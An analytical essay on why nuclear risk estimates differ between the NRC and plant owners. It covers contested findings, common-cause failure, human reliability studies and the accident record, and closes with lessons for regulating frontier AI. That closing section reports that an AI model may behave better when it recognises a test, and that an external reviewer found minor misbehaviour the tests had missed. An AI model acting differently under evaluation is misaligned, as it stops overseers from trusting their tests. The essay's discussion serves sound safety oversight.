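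The NRC accepted TVA's evidence in the case of the temporary wall. The wall was supposed to protect pumps that cool the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, but TVA had specified a sealant labelled "not for use under water", and the wall later failed a full-scale test. At the conference, TVA did not contest the leak but presented a vendor's analysis showing that the seals were less likely to fail once the reactor had shut down and its temperature and pressure had fallen. The NRC reduced its estimate of the probability of seal failure tenfold and changed the finding to green.

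Lochbaum's ratio of 779 presumably refers to the 27-hour plan, the only finding that remained yellow. If so, and if Lochbaum used the NRC's 1.4E-5, TVA's estimate was about 1.8E-8 a year, or one core damage accident in 56 million years. TVA could have reached that figure by multiplying a very low flood frequency by a very low chance that workers would fail at the essential tasks. There was little data to support either number. PRAs and SPAR models are more reliable for pumps and diesel generators, because analysts have data from thousands of tests.

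TVA paid no fine, partly because it had corrected the problems promptly, but the NRC ordered a supplemental inspection. The NRC noted when it announced the decision that no actual flood had threatened the plant's safety equipment.

### The dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving a 525-ton stator, the stationary part of Unit 1's main generator, when their temporary crane collapsed. The stator damaged electrical equipment that served both reactors and broke a fire main, which flooded part of the plant. The owner, Entergy, had approved the crane without a proper design review or a load test. Neither core suffered damage, so the question was how likely an accident had been in the circumstances. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014) gives both sides' estimates:

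| | Entergy | NRC, preliminary | NRC, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4.8E-6 (white) | 3.8E-4 (red) | 6E-5 (yellow) |
| Unit 2 | 1.8E-6 (white) | 2.8E-5 (yellow) | 2.8E-5 (yellow) |

Unit 1 was already shut down, so its fuel was producing relatively little heat. If its emergency diesels had also failed, workers would have had days to bring in power from the grid before the water level fell below the top of the core. The NRC first estimated that they would have had 96 hours and assumed that restoring power would take six days. Entergy said that they would have had 115 hours and showed that its staff had made a temporary connection in 4.4 days, or about 106 hours. That would have been too late by the NRC's first estimate but about nine hours early by Entergy's.

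The NRC accepted the 115 hours, which lowered its estimate to 2.6E-4, still red. It then agreed that workers would probably have restored power in time, but put the chance at 90% instead of Entergy's 97%. It said that in a real blackout they would have been working in heat and poor light, with fewer people and under more stress, on connections for which they had no procedures. Including the 90% chance of recovery lowered the estimate to 6E-5.

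Raising the chance of success from 90% to 97% cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 3%, but this does not explain the whole gap. If the NRC's estimate had fallen in proportion, to about 1.8E-5, the finding would still have been yellow. Entergy also counted on getting water to the reactor with a smaller pump that ran on temporary power. The NRC gave no further credit for this because it also required workers to run cables from an outside source through the damaged plant, and whatever stopped them from restoring the main supply might have stopped them from powering the pump.

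For Unit 2, Entergy listed three ways to restore power. The NRC said that its SPAR model already included one and that another would make little difference. The third was a backup diesel generator connected through equipment that the falling stator had damaged. Entergy argued that Unit 2's operators would have used it because they did not know about the damage. The NRC replied that Unit 1's operators did know and that the procedure required the two crews to coordinate. It said the operators would therefore have wanted the equipment inspected first. In some accident sequences, the core would have overheated within an hour, before the inspection could be finished. Counting the generator in the slower sequences would have lowered the estimate to 1.2E-5, just inside yellow.

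### When to credit a repair

Disputes like these are hard to settle because everyone already knows what worked. Entergy could point to a successful repair, but the NRC had to consider how the same repair might have gone in worse conditions. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010), in its volume on reviewing SPAR models, includes a checklist for crediting an alternative way of preventing core damage. Analysis or testing must show that it would work. Procedures and training must have existed at the time of the event. Plant conditions must allow people to do the work, and any supporting equipment and instruments must be available.

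Unit 1's temporary cables did not meet the condition about procedures, but the NRC still gave them a 90% chance of success because the workers would have had so much time. This seems reasonable, and a rule that gave no credit for improvisation would have left the finding red. But the decision also shows that two analysts with the same checklist could choose different probabilities. Near the thresholds of 1E-4 and 1E-5, a modest difference would be enough to change the finding's colour.

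### One failed diesel and the diesel beside it

The other recurring dispute arises when one of several identical components fails. In the loose-bolt example, the mechanic may have worked on both diesels, so the NRC's analysts raise the probability that a common cause has disabled the second one too. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) sets out the case for this adjustment. In the NRC's experience, it often accounts for a substantial part of a violation's estimated risk.

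At the imaginary plant, common causes account for 2% of diesel failures, so once one diesel has failed, the chance that the same cause has disabled the other is about 0.02. Adding this to the second diesel's own failure probability of 0.05 gives 0.07. For a 30-day fault, the NRC's estimate rises from 7.6E-6 to 1.1E-5, and the finding changes from white to yellow. The earlier calculation for a planned overhaul needed no such adjustment, because taking a working diesel apart is not evidence that the other is faulty.

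Licensees often reply that they tested the second diesel right afterwards and it worked. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the current handbook for these analyses, tells analysts not to reduce the common-cause probability for that reason. In the example, the chance of a shared failure is only 2% even after the adjustment, so the second diesel would nearly always pass. The analysis is meant to account for the small chance that it would have failed.

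The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the owner has shown that every bolt on the second diesel was tight, the plant was probably never close to losing both engines for this reason. But the NRC is rating the poor maintenance that left the first bolt loose, and the same mechanic could have made the same mistake twice. The NRC's question better suits a system that grades licensees' performance. The weakness is in the number used to answer it, which comes from industry records of many kinds of failure and may not apply well to loose bolts.

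Analysts could in principle use separate figures for each cause, such as design errors or bad maintenance. The NRC has developed preliminary ones but generally advises against using them, except to test how sensitive a result is. The categories in the failure database do not match the kinds of violation that inspectors find. For example, an instrument may drift out of adjustment because of poor design or missed maintenance. EPRI (2026) also found that the data for individual causes were sparse and the uncertainties wide.

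In 2025 the NRC conceded that part of its method exaggerated the risk. In some SPAR models, a common cause was as likely to disable diesels across two neighbouring reactors as within one. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found only 10 that involved more than one reactor. Most of these involved blocked or damaged strainers in water intakes, where debris or ice can affect both reactors at once. EPRI (2025) also thought the link between reactors was weak, though it questioned how systematically anyone had looked for such events.

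The NRC now tells its analysts to multiply the cross-reactor figures by 0.1 until it has better ones. For one site with four interchangeable diesels, the NRC's models had put the probability of losing all four to a common cause at 4.6E-5. Once one diesel had failed, this rose to 1.7E-3, about 37 times higher. The new rule cuts the second figure to 1.7E-4. Where this kind of failure dominates the result, the correction could lower a finding by one colour. It did dominate some past analyses, so licensees' complaints about it had merit.

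The NRC also found double counting. One plant's models put its five diesels in seven overlapping groups, each with its own common-cause failure, when one group was enough. But the models also assume that a common cause stays within one system, even though the same maintenance team may look after similar valves throughout the plant. This assumption still lowers the estimates.

### The handbook for the NRC's analysts

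The handbook's first aim is to make the NRC's own analyses more consistent. It draws on more than 900 events since 1969. Its four volumes cover accidents that start inside the plant, external hazards, reviews of SPAR models, and reactors that are shut down. The NRC last revised the first volume in December 2025. Besides common-cause failure, that volume covers how long a fault lasted, how long equipment has to keep running, which repairs to credit, and how to estimate human error.

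One of its rules covers how to represent a failed diesel in the SPAR software. An analyst can set the failure to "TRUE" or give it a probability of 1.0, but only "TRUE" makes the software raise the probability that the other diesels have failed too. The NRC tells analysts to use "TRUE" unless they can justify an exception. Unusually strong protection against common-cause failures at a plant might justify one. Ordinary precautions, such as testing the diesels on different days or using different maintenance staff, do not, because the industry's failure records already reflect them.

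For unusual events, analysts can depart from the handbook if they document their reasons. They can also anticipate some likely disputes, because the manual for each SPAR model includes a list, compiled from visits to the plant, of how the model differs from the licensee's PRA.

The handbook makes two NRC analysts less likely to rate the same fault differently. It does much less to reduce disagreements between the agency and a licensee, because it was written for the agency's staff and the licensee can still argue from its own PRA. It also cannot supply missing data. For example, a rule for counting the days a diesel generator was broken would not have helped anyone estimate how often the Tennessee River floods.

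### The 2026 changes to oversight

The NRC had updated and "rebaselined" the Reactor Oversight Process by September 2026 as part of its wider overhaul, according to the lawmakers' letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website. The lawmakers do not say whether this changed the colour boundaries or how the NRC treats disputed estimates. They asked the NRC to list and justify every change to its oversight, and to identify any inspection work it had postponed or narrowed to make room for the overhaul.

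The NRC was still using the four colours that summer. NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* describes a final decision of 29 June about a South Carolina plant whose licensee had failed since 2017 to plan or carry out maintenance on part of a steam-driven emergency pump.

The NRC also plans to change the calculation behind the colours by replacing the common-cause figures in the SPAR models at its next data update, which it had scheduled for 2026. The current figures start from one average for all kinds of equipment, while the new ones will start from separate averages for pumps, valves, strainers, diesel generators and everything else. Until then, the handbook recommends that analysts enter the new figures by hand whenever common-cause failure contributes significantly to the result.

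## How much the spread narrowed

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how much the standard, peer review and the SPAR models narrowed the spread. In such a test, several competent teams would analyse the same plant and answer the same question, once under the practices of the early 1990s and again under current ones, without seeing each other's models. Failure data and software also improved over those decades, so the test should include a control group that uses today's data without the standard or the reviewers. The Joint Research Centre's exercises of the 1980s could serve as a rough baseline, but someone would have to run a matching exercise under current practices.

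Such a test would have to compare more than total CDFs. The two imaginary teams' totals ended up within 25% of each other while their figures for one diesel generator still differed by a factor of 4.5.

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates also grows as more teams take part. If about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of three of a middle value, the highest and lowest would typically differ by a factor of about 4 with two teams, nearly 20 with six, and nearly 50 with thirteen. A comparison of two models, such as a SPAR model and a licensee's PRA, will therefore tend to show closer agreement than an exercise with many teams, even if the underlying disagreement is the same.

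Without a direct test, the evidence comes from fleet-wide figures, experiments on single parts of a PRA, and the accident record.

### The fleet's numbers, then and now

Siu and colleagues collected CDF estimates for 61 American reactors, mostly from licensees' requests to change their licence conditions. More than 80% of the estimates dated from 2008 or later. They ranged from about 4E-6 to 1E-4 a year, a factor of 25. The median and the average were both about 5E-5. In the earlier Individual Plant Examinations, the estimates for a single group of boiling water reactors had differed by a factor of nearly 900.

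The drop in the ratio from 900 to 25 can't be taken as the change in the spread between teams, partly because all 61 newer totals include fires and external hazards such as earthquakes, which the old examinations left out. Adding hazards can shrink the ratio even if no model improves. If two plants have CDFs of 1E-7 and 1E-5, and fires and earthquakes together add 2E-5 to each, the ratio between the plants falls from 100 to 1.5.

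The plants also changed. According to Thornsbury's minutes of the 2005 advisory committee meeting, Apostolakis asked why every plant now had a CDF below 1E-4. Cheok credited both better analysis and real changes at the plants. Denning wanted the staff to work out how much each had contributed, and they agreed to think about it. Eleven years later, Siu and colleagues gave the same two causes, also without saying how much each had contributed. They estimated that a fleet of 100 reactors would have roughly one core damage accident per century on the 1990s figures and one every two centuries on the newer ones, although some individual estimates had gone up.

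The sample may be missing some high estimates. The highest of the 61 estimates is about 1E-4, and the NRC's guide allows only the smallest increases in CDF when a plant's total is above that level. The owner of a plant with a higher total had less reason to apply, or a good reason to refine its model first.

Even a perfect sample would have the weakness of the original examinations, because each estimate describes a different plant.

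The licensees' submissions typically gave no numerical uncertainty for their core damage frequencies. Some full studies from the 1980s did, and in most of them the 95th percentile was at least about ten times the 5th. Those ranges typically left out uncertainty about the models themselves, so they don't measure the spread between teams.

Comparisons between SPAR models and licensees' PRAs have the advantage of covering the same plants. But the 2005 comparison, which found about 260 outliers, came after the standard and the first peer reviews, so it provides no baseline from before them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2015 tally covered only contested violations, for which the NRC's estimates were typically about ten times the owners'. Steve Long of the NRC told the committee in 2005 that the two sides often disagreed when a finding might be worse than green.

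### Thirteen teams and fourteen crews

The best experiments concern human error probabilities, the input that had varied most in the Individual Plant Examinations. Estimating these probabilities is called human reliability analysis (HRA). In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews from a working plant responded to simulated accidents in a full simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 15 specified actions.

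The organisers gave the analysts detailed descriptions of the scenarios but no results. The Halden staff documented the crews' performance without knowing the predictions, and the people assessing the predictions reviewed them before seeing how the crews had done.

There were two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. In one, the plant lost the feedwater that supplies its steam generators. In the other, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the easy version. Seven of the 14 failed in the hard version, in which a steam pipe had broken first and the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak were missing.

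The NRC's summary of the study calls the variation between the methods' predictions significant, even though the organisers had taken care to define each action strictly. In the tube rupture scenarios, the estimates for an action typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100, even after the assessors had set aside the highest and the lowest. In the feedwater scenarios, the factor was about ten. By then the analysts had seen the results of the tube rupture phase and may have learned from them, but the feedwater actions may also have suited the methods better.

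The teams also tended to be too optimistic about the hardest actions. Some identified the conditions that would trouble the crews but did not raise their error probabilities to match. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, adds that teams that had not studied the scenario properly missed the difficult steps, whichever method they used.

No method gave consistently high or consistently low probabilities. This matters particularly to regulators, who often assume that a simple method is cautious and use it for screening, reasoning that anything that passes must be safe. The NRC concludes in its summary that none of the methods may be suitable for this, and gives SPAR-H, the method used in its own plant models, as one of two examples.

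### Two teams with the same method

In the Halden study, nearly every method had only one team, so the organisers could not tell whether the method or the analysts had caused a difference. A second study used several teams for most methods. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account, and *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises what the study implied about differences between analysts.

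Four crews from an American plant ran three scenarios on the plant's training simulator. Of the nine teams of analysts, two used SPAR-H, two ATHEANA, two the quick method ASEP and two the Electric Power Research Institute's method. The ninth combined parts of several methods. Unlike the analysts in the first study, they could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors, as they would for a real PRA.

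| Scenario (and action) | Crews that failed | Difficulty, as the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor coolant pumps lose their cooling (2A) | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a tube rupture (1C) | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| The same scenario, a different action (1A) | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Tube rupture without complications (3A) | 0 of 3 | Easy |

Most teams ranked the actions in roughly the right order. For most actions, two teams using the same method came within about a factor of ten of each other. This spread is much narrower than the Halden result partly because two teams should be closer together than thirteen. If pairs of teams typically differ by a factor of five, a dozen teams using the same method would typically span a factor of about 100, so a shared method still leaves a lot of disagreement.

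SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other three methods. This is awkward for the NRC, which chose SPAR-H partly so that its analysts would treat every plant alike. But only two teams used each method, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Many teams underestimated the chance of failure at action 2A, which every crew failed. An estimate of 0.1 implies that four crews in a row would fail about once in 10,000 tries. Every team called 3A the easiest action, but their estimates of its failure probability differed by a factor of about 1,000, mainly because two were very low. Liao and colleagues took this as a sign that analysts have no agreed starting probability for easy tasks in good conditions, which are common in PRAs.

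The teams agreed most closely on a fifth action, 1B. Eight of the nine estimates fell within a factor of ten, and two were identical. But nobody could tell whether the estimates were correct, because no crew faced the situation. All the crews shut the reactor down by hand before the automatic shutdown that the action assumed.

Liao and colleagues traced most of the variation within a method to choices that its instructions left open. Analysts had to decide which steps of a procedure to count when they estimated how long an action would take. In some methods, the probability of error depends so steeply on the time to spare that a few minutes can change the result a lot. Analysts also had to decide whether a crew that made a mistake would notice and correct it, and some left this possibility out of their estimates because they preferred a cautious result. Others found that their method had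 no category for the problem they expected, so they stretched an existing one to cover it.

Apart from the easiest action, the estimates arguably varied less than in the Halden study. Some analysts had taken part in both studies, and most knew the earlier results, so feedback from real crews may have reduced the variation. The plant visits may also have helped, and the analysts may have found American crews easier to predict. The study could not separate these explanations.

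### The errors a simulator cannot measure

The two studies provide little evidence about small probabilities. If crews fail at an action one time in 20, there is about a 49% chance that all 14 crews will succeed. Bye notes that after 14 successes, the researchers could not tell whether the true probability of failure was nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The simulator gave strong evidence only for probabilities above roughly 0.05 to 0.1. In the Individual Plant Examinations, estimates of the chance that operators fail to lower a reactor's pressure ranged from 0.1 to 0.0001, and an experiment of this size could rule out hardly any of that range.

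Neither study tested the PRA standard or peer review, but both studies are still informative about them. The standard lets licensees choose among methods like these, and reviewers don't prescribe probabilities, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted several of the conflicting estimates.

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute responded by developing IDHEAS, a method meant to combine the best features of the existing ones and reduce the variation in estimates. A later version, IDHEAS-ECA, is now on trial. To find out whether it makes analysts agree, the NRC would need several teams to apply it separately to the same actions. It could then compare their estimates with the performance of real crews to check whether the estimates were accurate.

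### Six models of one digital protection system

Older nuclear plants rely on relays and analogue instruments to shut down the reactor and start the emergency pumps. Newer and refurbished plants use computers, and analysts have less experience of how those fail. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body for countries with nuclear programmes, ran a comparison called DIGMAP from 2017 to 2021. Six organisations from different countries each built a PRA of the same simplified plant with a digital protection system, as NEA's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) sets out. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.)

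*International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compares results from teams that were given the same plant, accident and invented failure data, so most of the disagreement had to come from modelling. The protection system had four identical divisions with many redundant parts, and each team had to decide which parts a common cause could disable together. The paper reports that these choices caused "an extreme variability of results".

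The participants then agreed on one cautious definition of the groups because their disagreement was hiding everything else they wanted to learn. This was sensible in a research project. They also discussed how likely the software was to fail and settled on figures that Porthin and colleagues call illustrative. They saw merit in both answers to one large question, whether a common cause could disable both halves of the protection system, and encouraged each team to calculate both.

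The later rounds therefore understate how much six independent teams would have differed. The participants had adopted a convention about which components fail together without discovering which ones really do, so a team that was right at the start might have had to give up a better answer.

A more realistic successor, DIGMORE, has five participants and adds backup and control systems to the plant. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, wrote in July that it was in its final reporting phase, with official endorsement expected by the end of the year. Common-cause failures are still hard to model. The model in *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture*, built for the DIGMORE case, includes only common-cause failures and other high-level events because its developers found the full common-cause calculations too difficult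 to handle inside the PRA.

The same group of experts also compared computer codes that estimate the effects of a radioactive release on people and the environment. Six organisations used six codes to model one imaginary release over flat ground. They ran the calculations three times and clarified the instructions between rounds. Dang and colleagues found that the clearer instructions reduced the differences caused by how people interpreted the problem. Large differences remained where the codes made different assumptions, especially about how radioactivity passes through food.

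This is encouraging, because some of the spread arises when teams answer slightly different questions, and defining the question more clearly removes that part without making the estimates less accurate. The definitions of core damage in the Individual Plant Examinations caused the same kind of avoidable disagreement.

### How teams can agree and still be wrong

The imaginary teams show why a smaller ratio is not enough. After the corrections for the standard, they still disagreed about the batteries and the grid. Suppose a reviewer persuades them to use the same battery life:

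| Battery assumption | Team A, per year | Team B, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team keeps its own | 7.0E-6 | 1.6E-6 | 4.5 |
| Both assume eight hours | 2.6E-6 | 1.6E-6 | 1.7 |
| Both assume four hours | 7.0E-6 | 4.2E-6 | 1.7 |

The ratio falls to 1.7 whichever assumption the teams choose. If the batteries last four hours, the first agreement has made Team A's estimate worse by a factor of 2.7, even though the lower ratio looks like progress.

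Several of the NRC's measures can produce this kind of agreement. Two models that share failure data or success criteria also share any errors in them. Comparing the SPAR models with licensees' PRAs led both sides to correct mistakes, but once two teams have revised their models after seeing each other's results, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

Most teams in the Halden study relied on the same convention, and it gave a wrong answer. Analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed at one task is more likely to fail at the next, and these teams estimated this effect with a model from THERP, an older method. In the feedwater scenarios, some crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all of those crews then started it in time to prevent core damage. According to the NRC's summary, most teams' estimates for the second task were too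 pessimistic. The usual model did not account for the change in the plant's condition or the crews' new information.

A regulator can still have good reasons to want agreement. Owners of similar plants should get similar decisions, and a shared mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it. In 2025 the NRC concluded that it had overstated common-cause failures across neighbouring reactors, and it could issue one correction for all its analysts. But until then, the mistake had affected every analysis that used those figures, and comparing one SPAR model with another would not have exposed it.

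### Apostolakis's objection and the staff's reply

At the end of the 2005 meeting, Apostolakis complained that the staff were avoiding model uncertainty. According to the NRC's transcript, he said that when there were several competing models, the staff resolved the uncertainty very quickly "by just approving one model or taking one model". His examples were the Westinghouse model of pump seals and SPAR-H. He was fairly sure that much of this was justified, but had the impression that the staff were dismissing the uncertainty.

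Cheok denied that. He said the staff knew the uncertainties existed, and that it was important to know where they were and how much they contributed to a decision. He conceded that the staff were not quantifying them. Apostolakis said he was not asking for that either, and liked the idea of starting from the decision. He cited a licensee that had assumed a human error probability of 0.5. Experts might disagree about the right value, but it could at most double, so he saw no need to settle the argument. The disagreement would have mattered more if the licensee had assumed 0.001, because the right value could then have been many times higher.

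The staff also showed Apostolakis a warning that the software displayed when an analyst opened a SPAR model. It listed the disputed assumptions that could affect that plant, with a rough score for how much each might change the plant's CDF. He thought this was an excellent start and suggested that the staff write it up as a report.

The reply is partly convincing, because a regulator has to use some model and a warning on the screen keeps the rejected alternatives in view. But Schroeder said the software had no real way to include these disputes in its results, so each analyst had to test them separately or account for them by judgment. He also said the staff considered an issue resolved when the NRC had reached a position in which it had strong confidence, whether or not the licensees agreed.

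Thadani recalled that the choice had mattered after a steam generator tube failed at Indian Point. Analysts redid the risk calculation to include uncertainty about the human reliability model, among other things, and reached different plausible conclusions about whether the event was red, yellow or white.

Apostolakis also pointed out that the scores described effects on total CDF, whereas many decisions depend on the change in CDF. Doubling a plant's total may not affect a decision, but doubling the change may push the change over a limit. Siu and colleagues, however, point out that a change in CDF is less sensitive to many uncertainties because the same model produces the figures before and after the change. Both points are right, because subtracting one figure from the other removes mistakes about unrelated equipment but not mistakes about equipment the change involves, such as a diesel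 generator that the licensee wants to take out of service.

### The accident record

American light-water reactors had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues derive a CDF of about 3E-4 a year from this record, which is six times the average of the 61 PRA estimates. After the Fukushima accidents in 2011, critics used similar worldwide figures to argue that PRAs were too optimistic.

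A single accident is too little evidence to show whether the PRA average is right. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the American estimate are about 1E-5 and 8E-4, and the PRA average lies well between them. If every reactor had had a CDF of 5E-5 throughout, the chance of at least one accident by now would still have been about one in six. With a CDF of 1E-4, roughly the average in the 1990s studies, it would have been about one in three.

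Analysts who count accidents also disagree with each other. In 2011, Cochran counted 11 accidents at the world's power reactors and got 8E-4 a year, then used a shorter list in 2012 that implies about 4E-4. Kaiser counted three, treating the Fukushima meltdowns as one event, and got 2E-4. Cochran's first estimate is four times Kaiser's, although both worked from the same history.

The NRC does not use the record as a test, mainly because the calculation treats all reactors as interchangeable. Siu and colleagues object that plants differ in design, site and operation, and that owners have changed them since the accidents, often in response to them. A rate that includes Three Mile Island partly reflects plants as they were in 1979. The NRC's staff gave similar reasons when a member of the public asked them to use global accident statistics in the licence renewal of the Davis-Besse plant in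 Ohio. A regulator also cannot use an average rate to predict what would happen if one plant tested its valves less often.

These are good reasons, although the first is partly circular, because Siu and colleagues support it with the more than tenfold differences in CDF between American plants, and those CDFs come from PRAs. They also accept that the record has some value as an independent view. They write that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their usual modelling practices.

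Waiting for more accident data would not help much. At the PRA average, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core damage accident every 200 years, and its owners would have rebuilt or closed the plants long before anyone could confirm the figure. The accident record would also not measure the spread between teams, because an average can be right even when the individual estimates are badly wrong in both directions.

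Analysts can check the parts of a PRA much better than its total. Pumps resemble each other much more than plants do, and plants test their pumps often. The NRC found that the failure rates in earlier PRAs were generally consistent with operating experience for selected components. Estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with experience for four of the five types it examined, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. Early PRAs relied on expert judgment for how often accidents begin, and those frequencies were higher than the later statistics. No comparable record exists for an operator error that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

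## What an AI regulator could copy

A regulator of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, would face the same problem as the NRC. Competent teams would get different answers when estimating the same risk, and the gaps would probably be wider than for nuclear plants. The NRC responded with a standard, peer review and its own plant models, all of which depend on things that nuclear engineering has and AI mostly lacks.

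### What nuclear models rest on

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of PRA for AI systems and explains why ordinary PRA does not fit them. An engineer can divide a power supply into generators, breakers and cables, look up how often each one fails, and combine the results in a fault tree. Nobody can divide a modern AI model that way, because its developers train it on data instead of designing it part by part. A model may also find routes to its objective that its developers never anticipated. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

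AI systems also change quickly. In early 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic had written another report, covering the models it had in July. At its 2024 pace, the NRC gives each plant's SPAR model a significant update only about once every eleven years.

Many AI risks involve people who are trying to cause harm, and the nuclear standard excludes sabotage and terrorism. Criminals look for weak points, and if a developer blocks one way of misusing a model, they will try another. The frequency of past attacks is therefore a poorer guide to future attacks than a pump's failure record is to its future failures.

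| | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure records | Decades of tests on pumps, valves and diesels | Few records, and some behaviour without precedent |
| Parts | Components that analysts can model separately | Trained networks that analysts cannot yet divide up |
| Life of a design | Decades, with occasional changes | Months |
| Similar installations | About 100 reactors in the United States | About five leading developers |
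| Deliberate attackers | Outside the PRA standard | Central to many of the risks |

In most of these respects, AI is more like the extreme flood at Watts Bar, for which analysts had little data, than like a diesel generator.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of developers at five. That is too few for the method the NRC used to find its 260 outliers, which was to sort components into groups of similar plants. But a regulator could study each of five companies far more closely than the NRC can study a hundred reactors.

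### A standard for AI risk models

The PRA standard can let nuclear analysts choose most of their methods because they already have well-established ones. A similar AI standard would need an agreed list of tasks and, for most of them, at least one method that specialists trust.

The list of tasks is fairly well developed. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, assessors first look for hazards in a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions it can take. This step serves the same purpose as the list of initiating events in a PRA. Assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The group has built a workbook for this, intended for regulators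 as well as developers.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the work into building scenarios and estimating how likely and how harmful they are. They insist on doing both, because an estimate made without scenarios may miss most of the risk, and there is no basis for weighing one risk against another without estimates.

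Methods for estimating AI risk are much less advanced than those for nuclear risk. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually omit part of the chain from hazard to harm. Most published estimates only measure what an AI model can do. A score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate, much as a pump's failure rate is an input to a nuclear plant's probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts still have to work out how many criminals would use the AI model for hacking, against whom, and with what result.

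*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is one attempt to cover the whole chain. The team worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose and refine nine scenarios. For each, they first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They then chose indicators, such as benchmark scores, to infer how much AI would raise each factor. Nine experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give separate estimates and revise them after seeing the group's. Language models also produced estimates, and one expert checked these for implausible values.

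That is a careful procedure, but much of the result depends on judgment. In nuclear work, the teams in the Halden study disagreed widely about human error, but analysts could later use operating records to correct early judgments of how often accidents begin. AI analysts could likewise use records of common attacks to correct their estimates, but they could not do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

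According to Touzet and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to model systemic risks. The NRC also asked for the Individual Plant Examinations without setting a common standard, and the results were inconsistent. AI developers could produce equally inconsistent results unless someone specifies what a risk model has to contain.

Some of the nuclear requirements would be useful before the methods mature, because they ask a team to disclose or explain something. The right-hand column here is invented:

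| Nuclear requirement | A possible version for AI misuse |
|---|---|
| IE-C12: compare the frequency of initiating events with generic data and explain differences | Compare the assumed number of attacks with incident records and explain differences |
| HR-D3: consider the quality of procedures and controls when estimating mistakes | Consider how long skilled attackers would persist when estimating whether safeguards hold |
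| DA-D5: use a recognised model for important common-cause failures | Estimate what happens if one technique defeats several safeguards at once |
| QU-E4 (2003 version): recalculate under different assumptions, singly and together | Recalculate with the assumptions of an outside critic, singly and together |

The second of these would rule out a weak method without naming it, as HR-D3 did. A developer that had only run an automated list of forbidden requests could not claim to have considered persistent attackers.

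An AI regulator could copy this part of the standard now. The capability categories would have to wait, because few organisations have the experience needed to establish "current good practice". The regulator would also have to revise the text far more often than the NRC does. American licensees who want to rely on the NRC's endorsement still use addenda from 2009, and an AI standard from that year would predate every system it was meant to cover.

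### Peer review inside the developers

Peer review needs qualified people who did not build the model, enough access to find its defects, and shared criteria for grading it. A regulator also has to see the reviewers' findings. Reviewers of AI now have some of this access, at least at two companies, but they do not have shared criteria.

METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report is similar in spirit to a nuclear peer review. Anthropic had concluded that the model was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It gave METR an unredacted version of the report and other material. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about the tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises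 a test, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Disclosing this was useful because a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have that evidence.

Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too. But METR had no numbered requirements to grade the report against, so its objections are harder to compare with another reviewer's. It also lacked the nuclear system's formal procedure for closing a finding.

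Reviewing a report also misses much of what could go wrong inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need roughly the access of an employee. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for some time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Nuclear PRA similarly misses the influence of a plant's management.

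In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. As written, this rule is stricter than the draft nuclear guide of 2018, which let a contractor review a licensee's PRA while doing other work for the same licensee.

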